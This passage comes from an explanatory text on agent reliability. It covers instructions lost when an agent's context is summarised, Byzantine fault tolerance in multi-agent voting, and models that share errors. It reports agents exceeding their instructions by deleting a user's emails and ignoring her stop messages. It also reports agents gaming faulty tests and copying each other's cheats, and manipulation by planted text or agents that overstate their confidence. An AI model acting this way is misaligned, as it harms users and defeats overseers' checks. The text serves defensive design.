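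In the refund example, suppose two of the three requests in flight soon appear in the ledger. The outcome of the third is unknown, and so is that of the refund waiting for a retry, because its first attempt may have worked. The report should give 122 completed refunds, two unknown outcomes and 176 refunds that never started. The manager can correct the 122 immediately but should leave the two unknown refunds until the payment service confirms what happened.

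Before relying on this procedure, a team should test it at each stage of a run, including while a tool is working and while a retry is pending. The test should count effects in the services' own records, since a harness can display "stopped" while a command is still running.

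## Keeping instructions intact when an agent's context is shortened

During a long task, an agent can lose an instruction that nobody has withdrawn. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the context approaches that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted histories of about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), which shrank by a factor of 182 on average.

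An agent that loses a rule when its context is compacted resembles a server that recovers from an incomplete checkpoint. Suppose a hotel's booking server crashes and restarts from a copy that lacks the last hour's reservations. It answers requests promptly but sells rooms already promised to other guests. The agent can likewise continue its task competently while breaking a rule it had committed to follow. Unlike a stale fact, the rule is still valid, but the agent no longer has it. A server could recover by replaying its whole history, but doing so would fill the agent's context again.

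### From the first turn to the forbidden email

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gives the example of a company whose agent must never email anyone outside the company.

1. The rule enters the agent's context at the start, for instance from a policy document.
2. A user asks the agent to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer. The agent refuses and sends it to a colleague instead.
3. The agent reads files and calls tools until its context is nearly full.
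4. The harness has a model summarise the history. The summary covers the state of the work but leaves out the rule.
5. The user asks again, and the agent sends the contract to the lawyer.

The model and the request are the same in steps 2 and 5. Chen's explanation is that harnesses use summaries to keep the task going, and an old rule unrelated to the current step competes for space with text the agent needs.

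Chen built nine tasks of this kind. Each begins with a rule, continues with harmless work and ends with a request that would break the rule. A program then checks the agent's tool call for violations, such as an address outside the company. The table shows the main results from 1,323 episodes with seven models.

| Condition | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
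| Rule in the full context | 0% |
| Rule given, then compaction | 30% |
| Rule given, then compaction, then rule restored | 0% |

Compaction sometimes kept the rule in the summary. Agents broke none of the rules that the summary kept and 38% of those it dropped. Both figures include tests in which planted text interfered with the summary, but a recheck of 81 compaction episodes found nearly the same rates, 0% and 40%.

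Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, while violations of general safety norms rose by 6. Violations of the rule against outside email rose by 62 points, but violations of a rule against disclosing a customer's social security number did not increase. Models are trained to refuse such disclosures even without instructions, so losing the written rule may not change their behaviour. A company that tests its agent only on general safety norms would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

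### Whether the summary or the agent is at fault

An agent might also stop following a rule simply because its context has grown long. Chen tested this with GLM-5.1, which never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. The model broke the rule in 60% of episodes when it received a summary that omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five company-specific tasks. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule in 15 episodes per combination.

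| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

In the main test, GLM never broke the rule after compaction, but it did so in about half of the episodes when it worked from another model's summary. Its good record came from the summaries it wrote, not from greater caution when acting.

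Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent is slightly too strong. The average violation rate in the table ranges from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across agents. A cautious agent reduces violations when the summary is bad, but a good summary reduces them more.

### Longer histories and realistic tasks

Wang and colleagues studied "side constraints", their term for instructions that limit how an agent does a task, such as "don't send any emails on my behalf". They placed 15 of these in long histories and found that, on average, 17% were still in the text after compaction. That average includes two methods that shorten the text without using a model to summarize it, which kept almost none of the constraints. Without those methods, the average would be about 23%.

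They also built an inbox test in which an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b had to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not act until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the user told it only to continue, and it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The instruction to wait was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times, so the true rate could be well above or below 30%.

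Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested larger commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. These two models' scores differed little whether the harness compacted the context early or late.

The summaries preserved the rules less well. In the program-building task, the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet or submit work that is not its own. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Each summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule stays missing unless someone restates it. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although the harness's instructions explicitly called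 for constraints that should persist.

Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the agent's ability to reread its code and notes from disk after compaction. The rules were only in the context, so it couldn't recover them. The researchers found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where the summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

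### Why the three studies differ

| Test | Rules that survived | Rule broken after the summary dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, nine short tasks | 23% to 88%, depending on the summary's length | 38% of episodes |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 25% | 37% of sessions |
| Salle and colleagues, building a program | 69% in the first summary, 36% in the tenth | 0.6% of chances |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | 81% | 29% of the rules that came up again |

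The length of the summary explains part of the difference in how many rules survived. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of surviving rules fell from 88% to 23%. The kind of history also matters. Wang and colleagues built some histories by joining more than a hundred separate chats, and a summariser could reasonably assume that a rule from the first chat no longer applied. In those histories, even GPT-5.4-mini kept only 7% or 28% of the rules, depending on its instructions. In histories from research tasks, it kept 98% with one set of instructions. A real coding session usually has one subject, and the user may repeat what matters.

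The last column varies mainly because the tests gave agents different opportunities to break a rule. Chen always ended by requesting the forbidden action, and in the inbox test the deletions were the obvious next step. Salle and colleagues counted every rule at every compaction, and between most compactions an agent had no particular reason to go online. Half of the constraints dropped in the coding sessions never came up again.

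The harm from lost rules in ordinary work is uncertain. In the program-building runs, agents broke 0.6% of the dropped rules before the next compaction and 0.3% of the kept ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the coding sessions, they broke 29% of the dropped rules that came up again, but also 19% of the kept ones. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction. Summaries lost rules across the studies, and Chen's test with the restored rule shows that this can cause a violation. A company whose agent is rarely asked to email outsiders might run it for months before discovering that its rule about such emails was gone.

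### Keeping, restoring and enforcing rules

Asking the summariser to keep every rule only partly works. When Wang and colleagues added this request to the summary instructions, the share of rules kept in the joined chats rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another.

**Keeping the rules outside the text that the harness compacts** works better. Many harnesses never summarise the system message, which holds the agent's standing instructions. Chen found that compaction caused no additional violations when a rule was in the system message, but raised violations by 50 points when the same rule came from the user. To preserve instructions that users give along the way, Wang and colleagues had a small model copy any lasting rule from each user message to a separate list, which captured 90% to 95% of the rules. The list would miss rules in documents the agent fetches, because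 the small model reads only what the user writes.

The harness then has to **restore the rules after each summary**. A list on disk is not enough, since an agent that has lost a rule has no reason to look for it. Chen's harness restored the rules word for word after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models. This did not make the agents too cautious, since in a separate test they completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary context. When a principal changes a rule, the harness has to replace the stored copy, or the agent will keep following the old one.

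Agents can still break a rule after it is restored. When Wang and colleagues repeated the inbox rule in the first message after compaction, agents deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. One probable reason is that some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so the restored rule contradicted the stated goal. A harness should therefore restore the user's original request along with the rule.

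For actions that could do serious harm, the developer should enforce the rule in the tool. An email tool that rejects every address outside the company works the same way whatever the summary contains. In the inbox test, the delete tool ran whenever the agent called it. If the harness had withheld that tool until the user approved a list of emails, the agent could not have deleted anything before then, even if it had forgotten the rule.

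Many rules have to remain in the context because code can't check them. For example, code can check a recipient's address but not whether an email reveals too much about a merger. When a tool enforces a rule, its refusal should name that rule.

### The OpenClaw inbox

A well-known incident in February 2026 may have begun when an agent lost a rule it had been given. The Fortune column *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, tried the agent OpenClaw on a small test inbox and then used it on her own. It started deleting her emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

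Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and not to act until she said so. In a post that Willison quotes, she gave her own diagnosis, which was that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and thought she might have missed something. The inbox test by Wang and colleagues, which they modelled on this case, shows that her explanation is at least plausible.

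A speaker quoted by Ahmed said the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it reportedly tried to delete emails.

Compaction does not explain why the agent carried on after Yue objected. Willison describes a screenshot in which she sent messages at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. telling it to stop, while it continued to issue commands. The harness may have held her messages until the current turn ended, or the model may have read them and continued anyway.

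### Who dropped the rule

Under the four questions, the email to the lawyer and the deletions were both unauthorized, because a rule still applies when a summary omits it. Nobody can unsend the email, though the deleted messages may still be in a trash folder. The agent can accurately report that it sent the contract, but it can't report that doing so broke a rule that is no longer in its context.

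The agent that sends the contract is carrying out a routine request and sees nothing forbidding it. If the harness used a separate program to shorten the history, the failure is an ordinary bug in the harness.

In most harnesses, however, the agent's own model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 kept rules that DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped, so a different model could have prevented the email, which makes the incident relevant to alignment under the test. On Christiano's narrow definition, it would usually still count as a mistake, since a model can leave out a rule just to be brief. It would be more serious if an agent left out a rule because it was already breaking it. Salle and colleagues raise this possibility, since such an agent has little incentive to restate the rule, but they do not show that it happens.

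The inbox sessions where agents deleted emails even though the rule had been restored are clearer, because the rule was in the context when they acted. In one of them, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, so a user who read the question would have assumed the emails were still there.

To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs the history from before the compaction as well as the summary, so the harness should save both. The reviewer can then rerun the last step several times with the rule restored. If the agent now refuses, the missing rule was probably the cause.

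## Trusting agents that may give wrong or dishonest answers

A summary that omits a rule misleads any agent that relies on it. Agents also pass each other wrong figures, invented search results and reports of tests that never ran, and the recipient often can't tell that they're false. A common safeguard is to ask several agents and accept the majority's answer. This works only if most of them are right, so a reviewer needs to know how many could be wrong at once.

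### Three parties and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined an army camped around an enemy city. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants by messenger, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

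Suppose a coordinating agent tells two others, A and B, whether to switch their servers to a new payment system. A's and B's servers must use the same system, or they will misread each other's records. One of the three agents may be faulty, so A and B also tell each other what the coordinator said.

| Faulty agent | Coordinator tells A | B says the coordinator told it | What A has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
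| B | Switch | Stay | Switch, because the coordinator is honest |
| Coordinator | Switch | Stay | The same as B |

A receives the same messages whether B or the coordinator is faulty, so it has to act the same way in both cases. It must switch when B is faulty, so it also switches when the coordinator is faulty. But a faulty coordinator tells B "stay" while A tells B "switch". By the same reasoning, B stays, and the two honest agents end up on different systems. Further messages don't help, because a faulty agent can repeat its false messages.

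Adding a fourth agent, C, solves the problem. Each recipient tells the other two what it heard, then follows the majority of its three values. If the coordinator is honest and C lies, A and B each hold two true values and one false one, so both follow the true value. If the coordinator is the liar, A, B and C are all honest, so they hold the same three values and reach the same decision.

A group of n members can tolerate f faulty ones only if n ≥ 3f + 1. If a smaller group could tolerate f faulty members, three generals could each simulate a third of that group and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Seven agents can therefore tolerate at most two faulty ones.

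Signatures remove this limit. If the coordinator signs its orders and nobody can forge its signature, B cannot invent a "stay" order. If the coordinator signs two conflicting orders, A and B compare them, notice the contradiction and follow a default they agreed on in advance. Three agents are then enough, and signed messages work with any number of traitors. A harness that posts each message once to a record that all agents read has much the same effect, as long as the record is reliable.

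A signature shows who gave an order but doesn't show that the order was sensible. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty radar can give meaningless readings, and their algorithms guarantee only that every processor uses the same reading.

### What the theory assumes

The bound for unsigned messages assumes that messages arrive intact, that recipients know who sent them, and that recipients notice when one is missing. A harness can come close to meeting these assumptions by delivering the messages itself and labelling each with its real sender. Three other assumptions are harder to meet with language models.

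The theory assumes a fixed limit on the number of faulty members, and somebody has to justify that limit. If each of seven agents is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the others, more than two will be wrong on about 2.6% of questions, and the guarantee doesn't cover those. The 2.6% estimate depends on the faults being independent, though the theorem does not.

Honest members must also follow the protocol exactly. A conventional program does so unless it has a bug, but a language model may miscount the votes or end the discussion too early.

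Finally, majority voting requires answers that can be compared. Lamport and colleagues note that it assumes working processors produce the same output from the same input. Two competent agents may write different emails or plan different trips from the same instructions, so a mismatch doesn't show that either is faulty. A harness can instead compare a structured decision, such as the account and amount of a payment. If it uses another model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, that model can be wrong too.

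### How much seven votes are worth

The table shows how often a majority of seven agents would be wrong if each agent is wrong 10% of the time.

| How the agents fail | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.27% |
| All together on 2% of questions, independently on the rest | 2.1% |
| Always together | 10% |

In the second row, a small share of mistakes common to all the agents makes the vote's error rate nearly eight times higher. Adding more agents could not bring it below 2%, because every agent is wrong on the same 2% of questions. In the last row, the company pays for seven agents, but their vote is no more reliable than one agent's answer.

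### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

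A panel of nine models from seven families was worth only about two independent votes in a test by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The measure is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, this gives 2.18. However many judges a company adds, the result stays below 1/r, or about 2.6.

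The best single model often beat the vote in Kohli's tests and in a legal test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing conclusions from a text (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other texts (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

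For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting could not identify which one. Comparing voting with the best model is slightly unfair, since nobody knows which model is best until they have tested them all. Kohli's first three tests also count the majority view of 100 people as correct, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible. But a separate test of choosing the better of two responses also gave two effective votes.

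Choosing among several models' answers cannot produce a correct one when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. On 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), every model was wrong, so no vote or other way of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. Because this limit depends on only 17 problems, a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably.

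Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine this rate. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three may be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. For the 67 models, the estimate from pairwise correlations was about 2.3% instead of 5.2%.

Developers often choose a checker from a different model family in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

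p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts and r is the correlation between their errors. In one set of their tests on 15 open models, pairing across families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26. For two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims, that would reduce shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping r at 0.36 and halving each checker's error rate would reduce them to 2.0%. In the tests themselves, mixing families lowered the rate of shared errors slightly with one way of reading the models' judgments and raised it slightly with another. A more accurate checker is therefore usually a better investment than a merely different one.

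A harness can find some of the errors two checkers share, without needing the right answers, if it gives each checker a claim and its opposite. If both checkers accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share at least one mistake. The method misses cases where both accept only the false claim.

Asking one model many times is weaker still. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and a newer one would score better, but repeating a question would still not correct a mistake that a model makes every time.

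### Agents that cannot settle on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether honest agents follow a protocol well enough to reach agreement. Each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, explained their choices to all the others and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. It counted as valid only if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

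Although no agent had any reason to prefer one number to another, only 41.6% of 600 runs without a traitor ended in valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four reached agreement in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Mentioning that traitors might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. The groups succeeded even less often, mostly because they ran out of time. They rarely stopped on an invalid result.

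A stalled group is easier to handle than one that settles on a wrong value, since a harness can detect the missed deadline and escalate. But this experiment provides little evidence on whether a malicious agent could persuade a group to accept a false value, because any honest agent's starting number was a correct answer. The malicious agents also followed a single strategy and had to send everyone the same message, so they could not send conflicting messages, which is how one traitor defeats a group of three in the Byzantine generals problem.

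The models are small, and stronger ones would probably do better. Without traitors, a few lines of code would do better still, because they could collect all the starting numbers and choose the lowest, and every group would agree after one round. Agents can supply the proposals, but the harness should count the votes and determine when to stop.

### A scheme that tolerates six faulty agents out of seven

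*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a voting scheme that works when 85.7% of agents are faulty, far above the one-third bound. Each agent attaches a confidence score to its answer. Agents adopt answers from neighbours with higher confidence, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

In one version of the scheme, the model outputs its confidence in its own answer. In the other, a small classifier called a probe uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer is right. The table shows how many of ten questions per task the group got right when six of the seven agents were faulty and all could communicate.

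| Source of the confidence score | Mathematics | Judging safe and unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The probe | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The "faulty" agents were weaker models that answered as well as they could and did not lie about their confidence. Zheng and colleagues also selected questions that the stronger model would tend to get right and the weaker ones wrong. In the probe version, exactly one agent in seven was right at the start, so the scheme only had to recognise that agent's answer, which the probe had learned to do from examples labelled as correct or incorrect. The result shows that a good detector of wrong answers can help a group of weak models reach the right answer, but it does not show that the scheme protects against a dishonest agent.

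Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the version with stated confidence against attackers that gave poor answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. They compared it with their own method, in which the recipient scores each answer:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores them too, ignoring any confidence they claim.
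3. It discards the lowest-scoring answers among those that score below its own, up to a set number F.
4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the agents repeat the exchange.

The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after six rounds, in groups of seven where everyone could communicate.

| Task and strong model | Attackers | Stated confidence | Recipient's score |
|---|---|---|---|
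| MATH, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Under the older scheme, a single agent that overstated its confidence could ruin the group's answer, because the others adopted its own. Scoring by the recipient prevented this, but the discussion still made the strong agents slightly less accurate in all four tests. In the last row, all four honest agents started with the right answer. They were four of the seven agents, a majority, so a simple vote on the first answers would have been right every time.

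Lee and colleagues did find gains with small open models, where the strong agents improved from 68% to about 72% on 500 mathematics problems. The method depends on agents recognising a good answer, and an overconfident agent may discard correct answers it receives. The tests used groups of seven and nine agents without tools, and only one kind of attacker.

### Why checking can beat the one-third bound

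These results are consistent with the theorem because the agents had information that the lieutenants lack. An agent that receives a proposed solution to an equation can substitute the number and see whether it works, while a lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from what others report.

Suppose seven agents have to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Six give wrong pairs and one gives 89 and 97. Anyone can identify the correct pair by multiplying the numbers in each, however many agents gave wrong answers. One honest agent with the right answer is therefore enough for the recipient to find it, provided the agent's message arrives and the recipient checks correctly.

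Many questions in an agent pipeline are not of this kind. If an agent reports that the manager approved a payment, reasoning about the report can't show whether it is true. The harness has to check with the approval service or require a signed approval. Without such a source, the group has to rely on what its members report, and the number of liars matters again.

The quality of an answer is harder to check than a multiplication but easier to check than hearsay. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) have several evaluators score every answer. Their system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. When each evaluator gives a single number, this is the ordinary median. If five honest evaluators give an answer 14, 15, 15, 16 and 17 points and two malicious ones give it 0, the average falls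 to 11 but the median is 15.

The system needs only a majority of evaluators to be honest, instead of two thirds, because it assumes signed messages and a known limit on network delay. These assumptions do not help if the honest evaluators all overrate the same wrong answer.

Published figures for fault tolerance can also mean different things. Classical algorithms work whatever the traitors do, as long as their number stays within the limit, while experiments with language models measure average success against particular attackers on particular questions.

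### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

A fixed limit on the number of faulty members also fails if faults spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

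When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions, which were labelled "accepted" if they had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every cheating agent wrote its own code, so checking for identical submissions would not have revealed that they used the same trick.

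Suppose a reviewer measures the 7% rate on single agents and then deploys seven of them. If they acted independently, more than two would cheat in about 1% of cases, so a system that tolerates two faults would look safe. However, at least one agent would cheat in about 40% of cases. If the system accepts that agent's cheating and shows it to the others, nearly all will cheat too. The team would then exceed the two-fault limit in about 40% of cases instead of 1%.

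Vaid measured how several safeguards affected copying:

| Safeguard | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An AI reviewer that rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats | 34% after seeing the cheat |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68%, compared with 96% without it |
| An honest agent's warning, when the cheat had no label | 20% |
| The same warning, when the system had accepted the cheat | 82% |

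Detecting a cheat is therefore not enough if other agents can still read it, because even though the label matters, the code shows them a method that works. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before accepting anything. Removing rejected cheats from the record would also make sense, although the experiments did not test this.

Some results are less alarming. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. A cheat also had much less effect on later work when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. On a new problem, 39% of those agents cheated, compared with 32% when the earlier agent had seen no cheat. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater led 30% of agents to cheat on one problem within a few rounds, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. The tests were also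 impossible to pass honestly, unlike most real tasks.

Google DeepMind saw cheating spread among its agents without having deliberately introduced it. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the group had exploited the flaw to get solutions to the other 34 accepted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that agents could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that it became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for useful techniques.

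Only 14% of the agents cheated, well below one third, yet every problem solved after the discovery had a false solution. The number of honest agents made no difference because the platform never put the proofs to a vote, and one accepted proof was enough to close a problem.

### What voting can do about each cause

Lamport and colleagues treat both broken components and deliberate liars as traitors. This is useful for a guarantee that must cover the worst case, but a reviewer who wants to know how many agents will fail together has to separate the causes.

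| Cause | Example | What a vote can do |
|---|---|---|
| Error by one agent | One agent misreads an amount | Outvote it |
| Error common to the models | Every agent misunderstands the same tax rule | Nothing |
| Outside manipulation | Planted text tells agents to pay a new bank account | Outvote it if few agents read the text |
| The agent's own aims | Agents hide a shortcut that earns them a better score | Help only if most voters do not share the aim |

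Protection against manipulation depends more on the number of sources than on the number of agents. If seven agents read the same web page, an attacker who controls that page may control all seven votes. Giving the agents different sources helps, as does preventing agents that read outside text from making payments. Innocent mistakes in a shared source also affect every agent that reads it. If seven agents read the same misleading success message, they will all report one charge when there were two.

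An agent's own aims are a particular concern when all the voters are copies of one model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws this conclusion from a 2026 incident in which misalignment seemed highly correlated across a swarm of OpenAI agents. It recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another model family.

That advice doesn't necessarily contradict Gorbett and colleagues' finding that mixing model families hardly reduces shared errors, because they studied factual mistakes, while Vaid found large differences between models in their willingness to cheat. A monitor from another family is probably more useful against shared tendencies, such as cheating, than against shared misunderstandings. The right monitor may depend on the task, since Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more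 often than GPT-5.5.

To find the cause of a bad answer, a reviewer can rerun the step with one thing changed. If removing the outside text changes the answer, manipulation is likely. If correcting a factual error changes it, the agent was probably mistaken. If the agent has clean input and correct facts but still breaks a rule it has read, its dispositions may be the cause.

The copied cheats are relevant to alignment by the four questions used for other incidents, because the instructions forbade them and another model in the same position reported the faulty test instead. Some may still be mistakes under Christiano's narrow definition of alignment, because agents often reasoned that an accepted submission showed the approach was allowed. A tax rule that every model misunderstands is usually an ordinary error, although it may cost more than the cheats.

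### When to vote, check or ask a human

If an outside check exists, it should be used before any vote. The harness can look up a charge in the ledger, run tests the agents have not seen, or confirm an approval with the service that issued it. The check has to cover what the principal cares about. DeepMind's grader, for example, confirmed that a proof was valid but not that its symbols still had their usual meaning.

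A vote is reasonable when no such check exists, the agents' mistakes are mostly unrelated and someone can undo a wrong result. Sorting support requests is a good example. The harness should collect every answer before the agents see each other's, then compare structured decisions and count the votes in code.

Before relying on the vote, a team should test it on questions with known answers. It should compare the vote with the best single model and record how often all the agents are wrong at once. A few dozen questions are too few for this. Even if the agents are never all wrong at once in 300 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

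A human should make the decision when nobody can check the answer and the action is irreversible, or when the question is what the principal wants. The harness should also escalate to a human if the agents stall or their vote is split. It should show the human the evidence as well as the vote count, because a unanimous vote can seem more reliable than it is. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

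Suppose an email asks a company to send a supplier's payments to a new account, and seven agents agree that the email is genuine. They have all read the same email, so their agreement adds little evidence. Before anyone changes the account, an employee should call the supplier on a number the company already had.
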